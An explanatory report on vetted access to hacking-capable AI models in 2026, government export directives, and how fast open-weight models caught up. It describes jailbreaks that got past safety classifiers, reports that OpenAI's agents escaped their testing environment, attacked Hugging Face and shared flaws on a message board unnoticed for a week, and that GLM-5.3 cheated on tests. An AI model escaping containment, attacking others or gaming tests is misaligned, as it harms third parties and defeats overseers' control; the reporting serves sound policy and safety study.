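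A more recent RAND study, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* (Tierney, Wilson and colleagues), examined 233 vulnerabilities from 2014 to 2022. Those in the software that runs large organisations' networks and servers lasted an average of 1,115 days, or about three years. That is less than half the earlier estimate of 6.9 years, but it doesn't show that vulnerabilities' lives are getting shorter. The study counted from the last major software release before a flaw's discovery until its patch, and it included only patched flaws, which left out all those still secret.

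A flaw discovered by AI remains exploitable at least until it is patched. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. A government can therefore keep using a flaw for weeks or months after losing exclusive knowledge of it.

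Governments can also use AI to replace the exploits they lose. Tierney and colleagues estimated that the Marine Corps would have to spend between $125 million and $375 million over five years to keep at least five working cyber weapons. That cost would rise if exploits stopped working sooner, but fall if new ones became cheaper to find. By replacing exploits as it lost them, an agency could keep its access to other people's computers even if no single exploit stayed secret for long.

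## Vetted access to cyber-capable AI models in 2026

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it let only about 50 organisations use it. In the eight months since, Anthropic and OpenAI have offered both a public version of their strongest models, with safeguards against use for hacking, and a less restricted version for customers they have vetted. The public has usually waited weeks at most for its version. The less restricted version still requires approval, though many more people can now apply.

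### Anthropic, April to June

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, had eleven named partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, Mythos Preview. It had already found thousands of unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to release other models of the same class once it could block their most dangerous outputs.

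On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The total was only about 200 organisations, and Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need such tools.

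In the same announcement, on 2 June, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release. Seven days later, it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and said the model's safeguards were robust enough. It also said it had spent the preceding weeks testing them with the American government and Britain's AISI, so the work must have been well advanced on 2 June. A prediction based on that day's statement would have greatly overestimated how long the restriction would last.

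### One model with different safeguards

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with Mythos 5 available only to Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. When a classifier detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for Mythos 5.

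More than 95 percent of Fable sessions never triggered a classifier, and in those sessions the public got essentially the same performance as the partners. But Fable made no progress on offensive hacking tasks when Anthropic tested it with the classifiers on. So the model became public 63 days after the first announcement of Mythos, while its riskiest capability stayed restricted. GPS worked similarly under selective availability.

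The arrangement fails if users can get around the classifiers, which is called jailbreaking. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of blocked behaviour, and did not find one. AISI made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks preventing all jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely. A jailbreak would give its discoverer some of the access that approved users have, but Anthropic could then fix the classifier.

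### From 200 partners to open applications

In August, Anthropic began offering the results of Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that customers can have the model scan their own code and suggest repairs, but can't ask it to write an exploit. Business customers of Anthropic's scanning service could use this from 21 August, 136 days after the Glasswing announcement.

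On 6 October Anthropic opened a new version of its Cyber Verification Program. The old version had relaxed the safeguards on weaker models for approved security workers. The new one also covers Mythos, in three tiers.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | 2 days |
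| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | 2 weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Restrictions on Mythos now depend more on what people can do with the model than on who can use it. An independent researcher with a paid account and a passport can apply to use it for defensive work. Writing exploits requires a higher tier, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company reviews every application for the highest tier with the American government. Glasswing members are moving to that highest tier.

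Mythos is also no longer the only Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6 percent without its safeguards on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, compared with 61.7 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 76.3 percent for the newer Mythos 5.2. Ordinary customers can use Opus 5.5 with the safeguards on, so Anthropic depends on classifiers to restrict this capability in its general models too.

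### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI began earlier and admitted more people. In February 2026 it started a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, in which individuals who verified their identity would have fewer security requests blocked. OpenAI also invited applications from researchers who needed more permissive models (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, it expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tier could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests.

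OpenAI trains a separate variant for vetted users and has usually released it after the general model. Anthropic instead changes the safeguards around one model.

| Vetted version | Announced | General model it is based on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | 14 April | GPT-5.4, already public |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 7 May | GPT-5.5, public about two weeks earlier |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 10 August | GPT-5.6, public since 9 July |
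| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | GPT-6 Astra, released from 3 September |

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) reports that verified defenders could get GPT-5.5 to write a working exploit for a known flaw in a popular web framework, but ordinary users could not. Only users of GPT-5.5-Cyber could also get the model to run the exploit against a live server. OpenAI did not intend this variant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so approved users mainly gained permission to use skills that the public model already had.

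In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers under a programme called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gave approved defenders GPT-5.6 without some of its safeguards, and Daybreak Red gave them GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that in tests with advanced security requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95 percent, the Blue version to 2 percent and the public version to 1.5 percent. Counting everyone in Daybreak would therefore greatly overstate how many people could use its models for advanced hacking.

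GPT-6 Cyber is more capable as well as more permissive. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), it developed working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 Linux flaws it reproduced, while the public version of GPT-5.6 managed 166 with the same tools. OpenAI gave it first to selected Daybreak Red customers and plans to extend it to the rest.

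### The government's part

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June, hours after Anthropic expanded Glasswing, as CyberScoop reported. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order calls for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says that it does not create a licensing requirement. If developers follow the framework, the government may have access to a new model up to a month before ordinary customers do.

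Ten days later, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a mandatory export-control directive from the government. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Americans therefore lost access too, which had not happened under the old export controls on encryption.

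The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says the government's letter did not explain its security concern in any detail, but the case for the directive is fairly easy to reconstruct. Classifiers were the main barrier between the public and the strongest hacking capability on the market, and someone had got past them within three days. Officials could not immediately know how much further the method would go, and a suspension, unlike an attack, could be reversed later.

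Anthropic answered that the method had exposed only minor flaws and that other public models could find them too. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the method once produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and that every other model the company tested could do the same, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

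Anthropic seems to have been right on the technical point. It was judging its own product, but anyone with access to the other models and the report could repeat the comparison. Anthropic also says that testers from the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The dispute did lead Anthropic to train a new classifier that blocks the Amazon method more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

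The directive didn't cover Mythos Preview, so foreign Glasswing partners could apparently keep using it. Anthropic considered that model comparable to Mythos 5, which the government had just barred them from using, or only slightly weaker.

On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter referred to "certain trusted partners", according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

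OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government, and said the government had requested the limited release. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI publicly objected to such a process becoming the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders. OpenAI complied because it thought this was the quickest way to a wider release, which followed on 9 July. Compliance was formally voluntary, but the government had just forced OpenAI's main competitor to withdraw a product.

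The government has not published its list of trusted partners. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell how a company qualifies for the list, or how long the government expects such restrictions to last.

The American military was the first user in most of the older cases, but it has officially banned its own use of Mythos. The Pentagon, which has a separate dispute with Anthropic over safeguards, affirmed the ban on 3 September, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

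### Use inside the laboratory

The 63-day public wait is counted from the April announcement, so it leaves out the weeks when Anthropic and its partners were already using Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not say when that use began. If it began six weeks before the announcement, the public waited about 105 days for a model of this class.

The date is slightly better for GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that by 7 August OpenAI had tested the model enough to say that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed the release while it strengthened the safeguards. On 3 September it gave Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak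 and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days". OpenAI's staff therefore had the model at least 27 days before either group did.

Some models never reach customers. According to Fortune (2026), an OpenAI model that the company has neither released nor named played a key role in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI has since deactivated the model. Outsiders learned of it because of the break-in. A developer could keep a stronger model for its own use for months without outsiders knowing when that exclusive use began.

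### Unauthorised use and copying

The Hugging Face break-in was also a case of unauthorised use, though no outsider had stolen the models. OpenAI's own AI agents broke out of their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face. Two employees later described how the agents had set up a message board to share the flaws they found. OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it happened. It then paused the training of new models for two weeks and isolated its testing environments more thoroughly.

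An attack by an organization's own software went unnoticed for a week, and a careful thief would be harder to notice. A lack of reported thefts would therefore be weak evidence that a restricted model had stayed exclusive.

Anthropic also says it has identified large-scale attempts by developers in authoritarian countries to train their own models on its models' answers. Fable's classifiers are supposed to detect such attempts and pass them to the weaker model. If they miss one, the developer could produce a copy without the original safeguards.

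### Reasons for the restrictions, and objections

Anthropic restricted Mythos mainly to give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. In June it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) agrees that dangerous capabilities need controls but argues for admitting as many legitimate defenders as possible. OpenAI did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". In practice it still decides who gets its most permissive models, but it relies more than Anthropic on automatic identity checks.

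In *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, Nolan (2026) raised the possibility that the real risks were already present outside Mythos. If attackers could get similar results from other models, the restriction would mostly have inconvenienced defenders. Whether attackers could do so depends on how soon other models caught up.

Another objection is that calling a model too dangerous to sell is effective advertising. Anthropic did get a lot of attention, but publicity can't be the whole explanation, because the flaws were real and software makers including Mozilla fixed hundreds of them.

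The restrictions can also be profitable. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that selective access lets both companies make money from dangerous capabilities while keeping them from the public. Once participants had used their free credits, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Mythos 5 cost less than half as much. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits and gave up sales to everyone outside the programme for two months. A company interested only in revenue would probably have released a filtered version sooner.

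The objection about favouring large companies has more support. The first Glasswing partners included the biggest technology firms and several leading security companies, and other organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic to let them in. OpenAI later allowed companies such as Cisco, CrowdStrike and IBM to build its restricted models into products they sell. A small competitor without access would struggle to match those products. Anthropic argues that fixing widely used software protects the most people. That justifies starting with large firms, but not keeping small ones out for long. The October programme reduces this problem, because a small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and can document its work.

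### How long the restrictions have lasted

The table counts from public announcements to 5 December 2026. Restrictions still running are censored cases.

| Restriction | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public model of the Mythos class | 7 April | 9 June | 63 days |
| Mythos without its cyber safeguards, approved users only | 7 April | Still running | At least 242 days |
| OpenAI's special cyber models, approved users only | 14 April | Still running | At least 235 days |
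| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June | 30 June | 18 days |
| GPT-5.6, selected partners only | 26 June | 9 July | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak organisations first | 3 September | Planned for September | Probably days |

The 63-day figure is slightly misleading because the government's directive interrupted the public release after three days. The public has had lasting access to a model of this class only since 1 July, 85 days after the Glasswing announcement.

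The restriction on Mythos has also become much looser over the 242 days. At first about 50 organisations had access, and after 182 days any individual who did security work could apply to use it for defence. Anyone who wants to use it to write exploits must still belong to an approved organisation.

The six rows measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. The short periods are delays before a general model went on sale with safeguards. The long ones are periods of restricted access to hacking capabilities that neither company has promised to give the public, so they could continue for years.

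## How soon competitors and open-weight models matched the restricted ones

OpenAI first withheld a language model in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but kept back the largest version because it feared that the model's unusually fluent text would be used for spam and fake news. It then published bigger versions in stages and released the full model on 5 November. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, had already published their own version of the same size on 22 August, 189 days after OpenAI's announcement and 75 days before the full release. They worked from OpenAI's paper, collected their own training text and estimated the cost at about $50,000.

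GPT-4 took longer to match. OpenAI released it to paying customers in March 2023 and published almost nothing about how it was built. The open-weight Command R+ matched the original GPT-4 in April 2024, after about 13 months, on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which also matched GPT-4 on standard tests, followed in July 2024, after 16 months. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so counting from then adds about seven months to both figures.

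Lags have been shorter since. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the release dates of several large open-weight models with those of the first public closed models to get the same scores on an index of general ability. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 and Amazon Ergo 175.

Llama 3.1 405B came out 16 months after the original GPT-4 and was much better than it. It scored as well as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released 71 days earlier, in May 2024. Measuring back from a new open-weight model to the best closed model it matches always gives the shortest lag, because the weaker closed models it overtakes are older. A developer that restricts one particular model needs to know how long others will take to match that model, which is usually longer than Raschka's figures.

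### GPT-5.5 against Mythos Preview

The first serious rival to Claude Mythos Preview was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another closed-weight model, released about two weeks after Anthropic's announcement in April 2026. AISI tested both on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that no model had completed before Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, and that GPT-5.5 did better on shorter hacking puzzles.

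The gap looked wider in May, when AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. This version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). GPT-5.5 did not complete Cooling Tower, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

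Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to these two versions. The early version was an internal snapshot, and Anthropic's partners received the much stronger April version. People who thought GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos were often comparing it with the early version. On many of the tests, the leading models had also nearly reached the highest possible score, which left little room for a better model to score higher.

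Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests into a single index, including newer ones on which models had not yet reached the top scores. The April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). This suggests that Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by about 4 months, though the intervals overlap.

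OpenAI had passed Mythos Preview by September at the latest. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* index scores of 162 for GPT-5.5, 165 for Mythos Preview and 171 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September. OpenAI therefore lagged by between two weeks and five months, depending on whether GPT-5.5 counts as a match. GPT-5.6 may well have closed the gap in the summer.

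### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI found clear evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at turning a known flaw into a working attack, but much weaker evidence that it was better at finding flaws. The companies testing it reported an unusually high number of serious vulnerabilities. At 21 large organisations, the number was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic's free credits paid for a lot of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

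AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. If so, the public already had part of the restricted capability on the day of the announcement. But recognising a known flaw is much easier than searching a whole program for a new one. People also have to check false alarms, and Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview raised fewer of them, partly because it could test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it.

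The results from curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, support AISLE. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Curl is only one program, and a hard test because others had already searched it so thoroughly, but the result suggests that exclusive access to Mythos Preview gave its users less of an advantage in finding flaws than in exploiting them.

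### AISI's July study

AISI's July study is the most careful measurement of the open-weight lag. It used 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest needed only a general technical background, and the eight hardest needed at least ten years of experience in cybersecurity. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI also gave the models ten attempts at The Last Ones, a test with 32 steps and about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

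DeepSeek V4-Pro was 5 months behind on the short tasks, but on the network attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and had not been a leading cyber model. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, did better on both. It lagged by 4 to 7 months, compared with the 6 to 10 months that AISI had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, likewise found GLM-5.2 about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

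The open-weight models were also cheaper. The table uses the developers' advertised prices. The short tasks are those that both models in the pair solved every time.

| Task | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Short task | Claude Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Short task | Claude Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |
| Network attack, 100 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
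| Network attack, 100 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |

The last row makes DeepSeek V4-Pro look like a better bargain than it was, because the cheap attempts did not get very far.

AISI's simulated networks had no one defending them, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. When a model got stuck, the testers could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. They also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

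AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April, though some commentators had already assumed they would. CAISI's full report on GLM-5.2 found it significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, so *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) was premature in claiming in late June that open-weight models had closed the gap with the frontier.

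### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American institutes, found the model well ahead of GLM-5.2 and well behind the best closed models. On the test called The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

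The gap was larger on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running its own commands on the target, whereas the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes called the assessment preliminary and based their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench alone.

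Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, less than four months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. By then, four publicly released closed models had also completed it, and the best two succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

The next open-weight model, GLM-5.3, came much closer. Z.ai, another Chinese company, announced it on 14 August and also tried vetted-first access. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company held back the weights for two weeks because of the cyber risk and let selected security partners use the model in the meantime.

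Anthropic itself announced that its head start was over. On 29 September 2026, its researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making a competitor look dangerous, but had little reason to exaggerate how quickly others had caught up with its own restricted model.

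Epoch AI's index puts GLM-5.3 slightly lower. Mantell and Stewart score it at 160, between GPT-5.4 at 157 and GPT-5.5 at 162, with Mythos Preview still five points ahead. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights on 4 November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the open-weight model matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 on Doing Life, a company network with antivirus software on every machine. Neither model completed the hardest network, Zero Energy.

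Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. A model that succeeds 20 percent of the time would score at least 3 out of 10 in about a third of such tests. But the results were similar on all three networks, which makes a large difference between the models less likely. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, put the cost of a successful run at about $42. The testers had to switch off the safeguards on Mythos 5, while Kimi K3.1 Pro carried out every task as released.

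This is surprising because Moonshot had tried to make the model worse at hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had cut hacking data before it published the weights. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (AsiaOne, 2026) links this to fears that AI could greatly boost hacking. Without scores from before the cut, outsiders cannot tell how much difference it made, but the model clearly kept a great deal of skill. Anyone with the weights could also train the model further on hacking data.

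| Closed model | Open-weight model | What the open-weight model matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | GLM-5.2, June | Average score on short tasks | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June | Progress through The Last Ones | Nearly 7 months |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | Kimi K3, late July | Completing The Last Ones at least once | Under 4 months |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | GLM-5.3, about 28 August | Building complete exploits, in Anthropic's judgement | Nearly 5 months |
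| Mythos 5, 9 June | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November | Success on three new networks | Nearly 5 months |

Mythos 5 is modestly better than Mythos Preview, so Kimi K3.1 Pro has presumably matched both. The public had an equivalent of Mythos Preview after 143 days if GLM-5.3 counts, and after 211 days if only Kimi K3.1 Pro does. Both figures would be longer if they included the weeks before April when Anthropic and its partners were already using the model. Anthropic still requires approval for Mythos without its cyber safeguards, but anyone can now download a model with similar hacking ability.

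### Why the measurements disagree

The estimates differ partly because they use different end dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on Raschka's index when its weights came out, and 93 days behind a month later, because no better open-weight model had appeared. Epoch AI's figure of 6 to 7 months for cyber skills also seems to run to October, when it published the comparison, rather than to the release of GLM-5.3 in late August. If the count ends at that release, the same scores give a lag of about 4 to 6 months, close to AISI's result.

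The choice of test matters even more. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym, 84.5 percent to 83.8, but lost on ExploitBench, 54.4 to 78.0. On CyberGym, a model has to crash a program using a known flaw, and Epoch AI considers the test essentially saturated. On ExploitBench, a model has to get from the crash to control of the machine. Z.ai acknowledged that GLM-5.3 was better at finding and confirming flaws than at the later stages of an attack, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

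A lag in months can also stay the same while the difference in ability grows. AISI estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long they would take a person. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. An open-weight model 5 months behind the leader could complete tasks about two thirds as long as the leader's at the slower rate, and about half as long at the faster one. Open-weight models could therefore have fallen further behind in ability even if the gap in months had "broadly held", as AISI found in December.

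### What matching scores leave out

A high score does not always reflect skill. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks but broke its instructions in separate tests. Testers who miss this kind of cheating will make the lag between restricted and open-weight models look shorter than it is.

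Simulated attacks also leave out some of the difficulties of real ones. In The Last Ones, the model starts inside the network, and the designers made sure a path to the target exists. A real attacker has to get in first and may find no such path. The newer networks are more realistic, but ordinary companies also have staff who notice strange activity.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) defends an earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos in April. Lambert's evidence was that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. After a wave of serious vulnerabilities came to light in October, Lambert became less confident but largely stood by the argument, because finding an exploit is only one of several steps an attacker must take to cause harm.

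Researchers at Epoch AI have already used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish the code of a fix before most users receive the update, so anyone can study it and work out what was wrong. With one of the exploits, visiting a website was enough to let an attacker copy files from the visitor's computer. The attacker would still have to attract victims to the site before they updated their browsers. This capability is useful to criminals, but much narrower than being able to break into any chosen target.

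### What shortens the lag

Developers can catch up faster by training on a stronger model's answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. If he is right, Moonshot worked quickly, because Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Fable, which was offline for about half that time. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that copying could explain why Kimi K3 was good at most things but poor at hacking, since the copied answers may have covered mainly general knowledge and programming. Fable's safeguards would also have limited what Moonshot could copy about hacking, because they passed questions on that subject to a weaker model.

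The White House wrote in a memorandum of 23 April that copied models only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". Lebovic (2026) replied the next day, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, and gave the cyber skills of GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. Kimi K3.1 Pro supports Lebovic's view, since Moonshot's models were weak at hacking for only about three months, whatever Moonshot copied.

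Restricting access makes this kind of copying harder, because a rival cannot train on answers it never sees, but it does not stop the rival from using the same methods. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and hid the full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released an open-weight equivalent 130 days later and published a description of its training method that other developers could follow.

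Hacking skill may also come from general training. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score in two months, although Z.ai had not changed the base model. KrASIA reports that the company had expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Z.ai had not trained GLM-5.3 specifically for cybersecurity and called the new skills "emergent". General training could also help explain why Kimi K3.1 Pro was still good at hacking after Moonshot had cut the hacking data. Companies will find it difficult to sell a good programming model that is not also good at hacking.

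After an open-weight model first matches a restricted one, falling costs spread the capability further. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly 3 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.5 terabytes even when heavily compressed, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Most users therefore have to rent hardware or pay a hosting company, which can refuse suspicious customers. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year. A criminal with such a card could run one of these smaller models without relying on a company that might refuse service.

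## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The public got an equivalent of Claude Mythos Preview after five to seven months, but waited about 36 years for satellite pictures as sharp as the government's and still has no access to nuclear weapons. The table compares the cases, counting from first working use to 5 December 2026. "Over" means we know only a minimum, usually because the period hasn't ended. A dash means there is no usable date or the measure does not apply.

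| Case | Start | Rival lag | Public lag | Restriction period | Effective end | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetron radar | August 1940 | 4½ years | 6 years | 6 years | May 1945 at the earliest | Capture, then release |
| Window | Spring 1942 | About zero | 1¼ years | 1¼ years | Late 1943, in part | Its own first use |
| Proximity fuze | January 1943 | Over 2.3 years | Over 83 years | 1.9 years | May 1945 at the earliest | Nothing before Germany surrendered |
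| Atomic bomb | July 1945 | 4.1 years | Over 81 years | Over 80 years | Mid-1950s, against the Soviet Union | Soviet industry, helped by spies |
| Hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | 3.1 years | Over 74 years | Same law | – | Soviet development |
| Nuclear reactors | December 1942 | – | 15 years | 8 years | 1957 | Release to licensed companies |
| RSA encryption | November 1973 | Unknown | 3.3 years | 24 years | April 1977 | Rediscovery |
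| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | Unknown | 16 years | 20 years | 1990 | Rediscovery |
| Exports of DES-strength encryption | 1977 | – | – | 21 years | September 1992, for people willing to install PGP | Free software |
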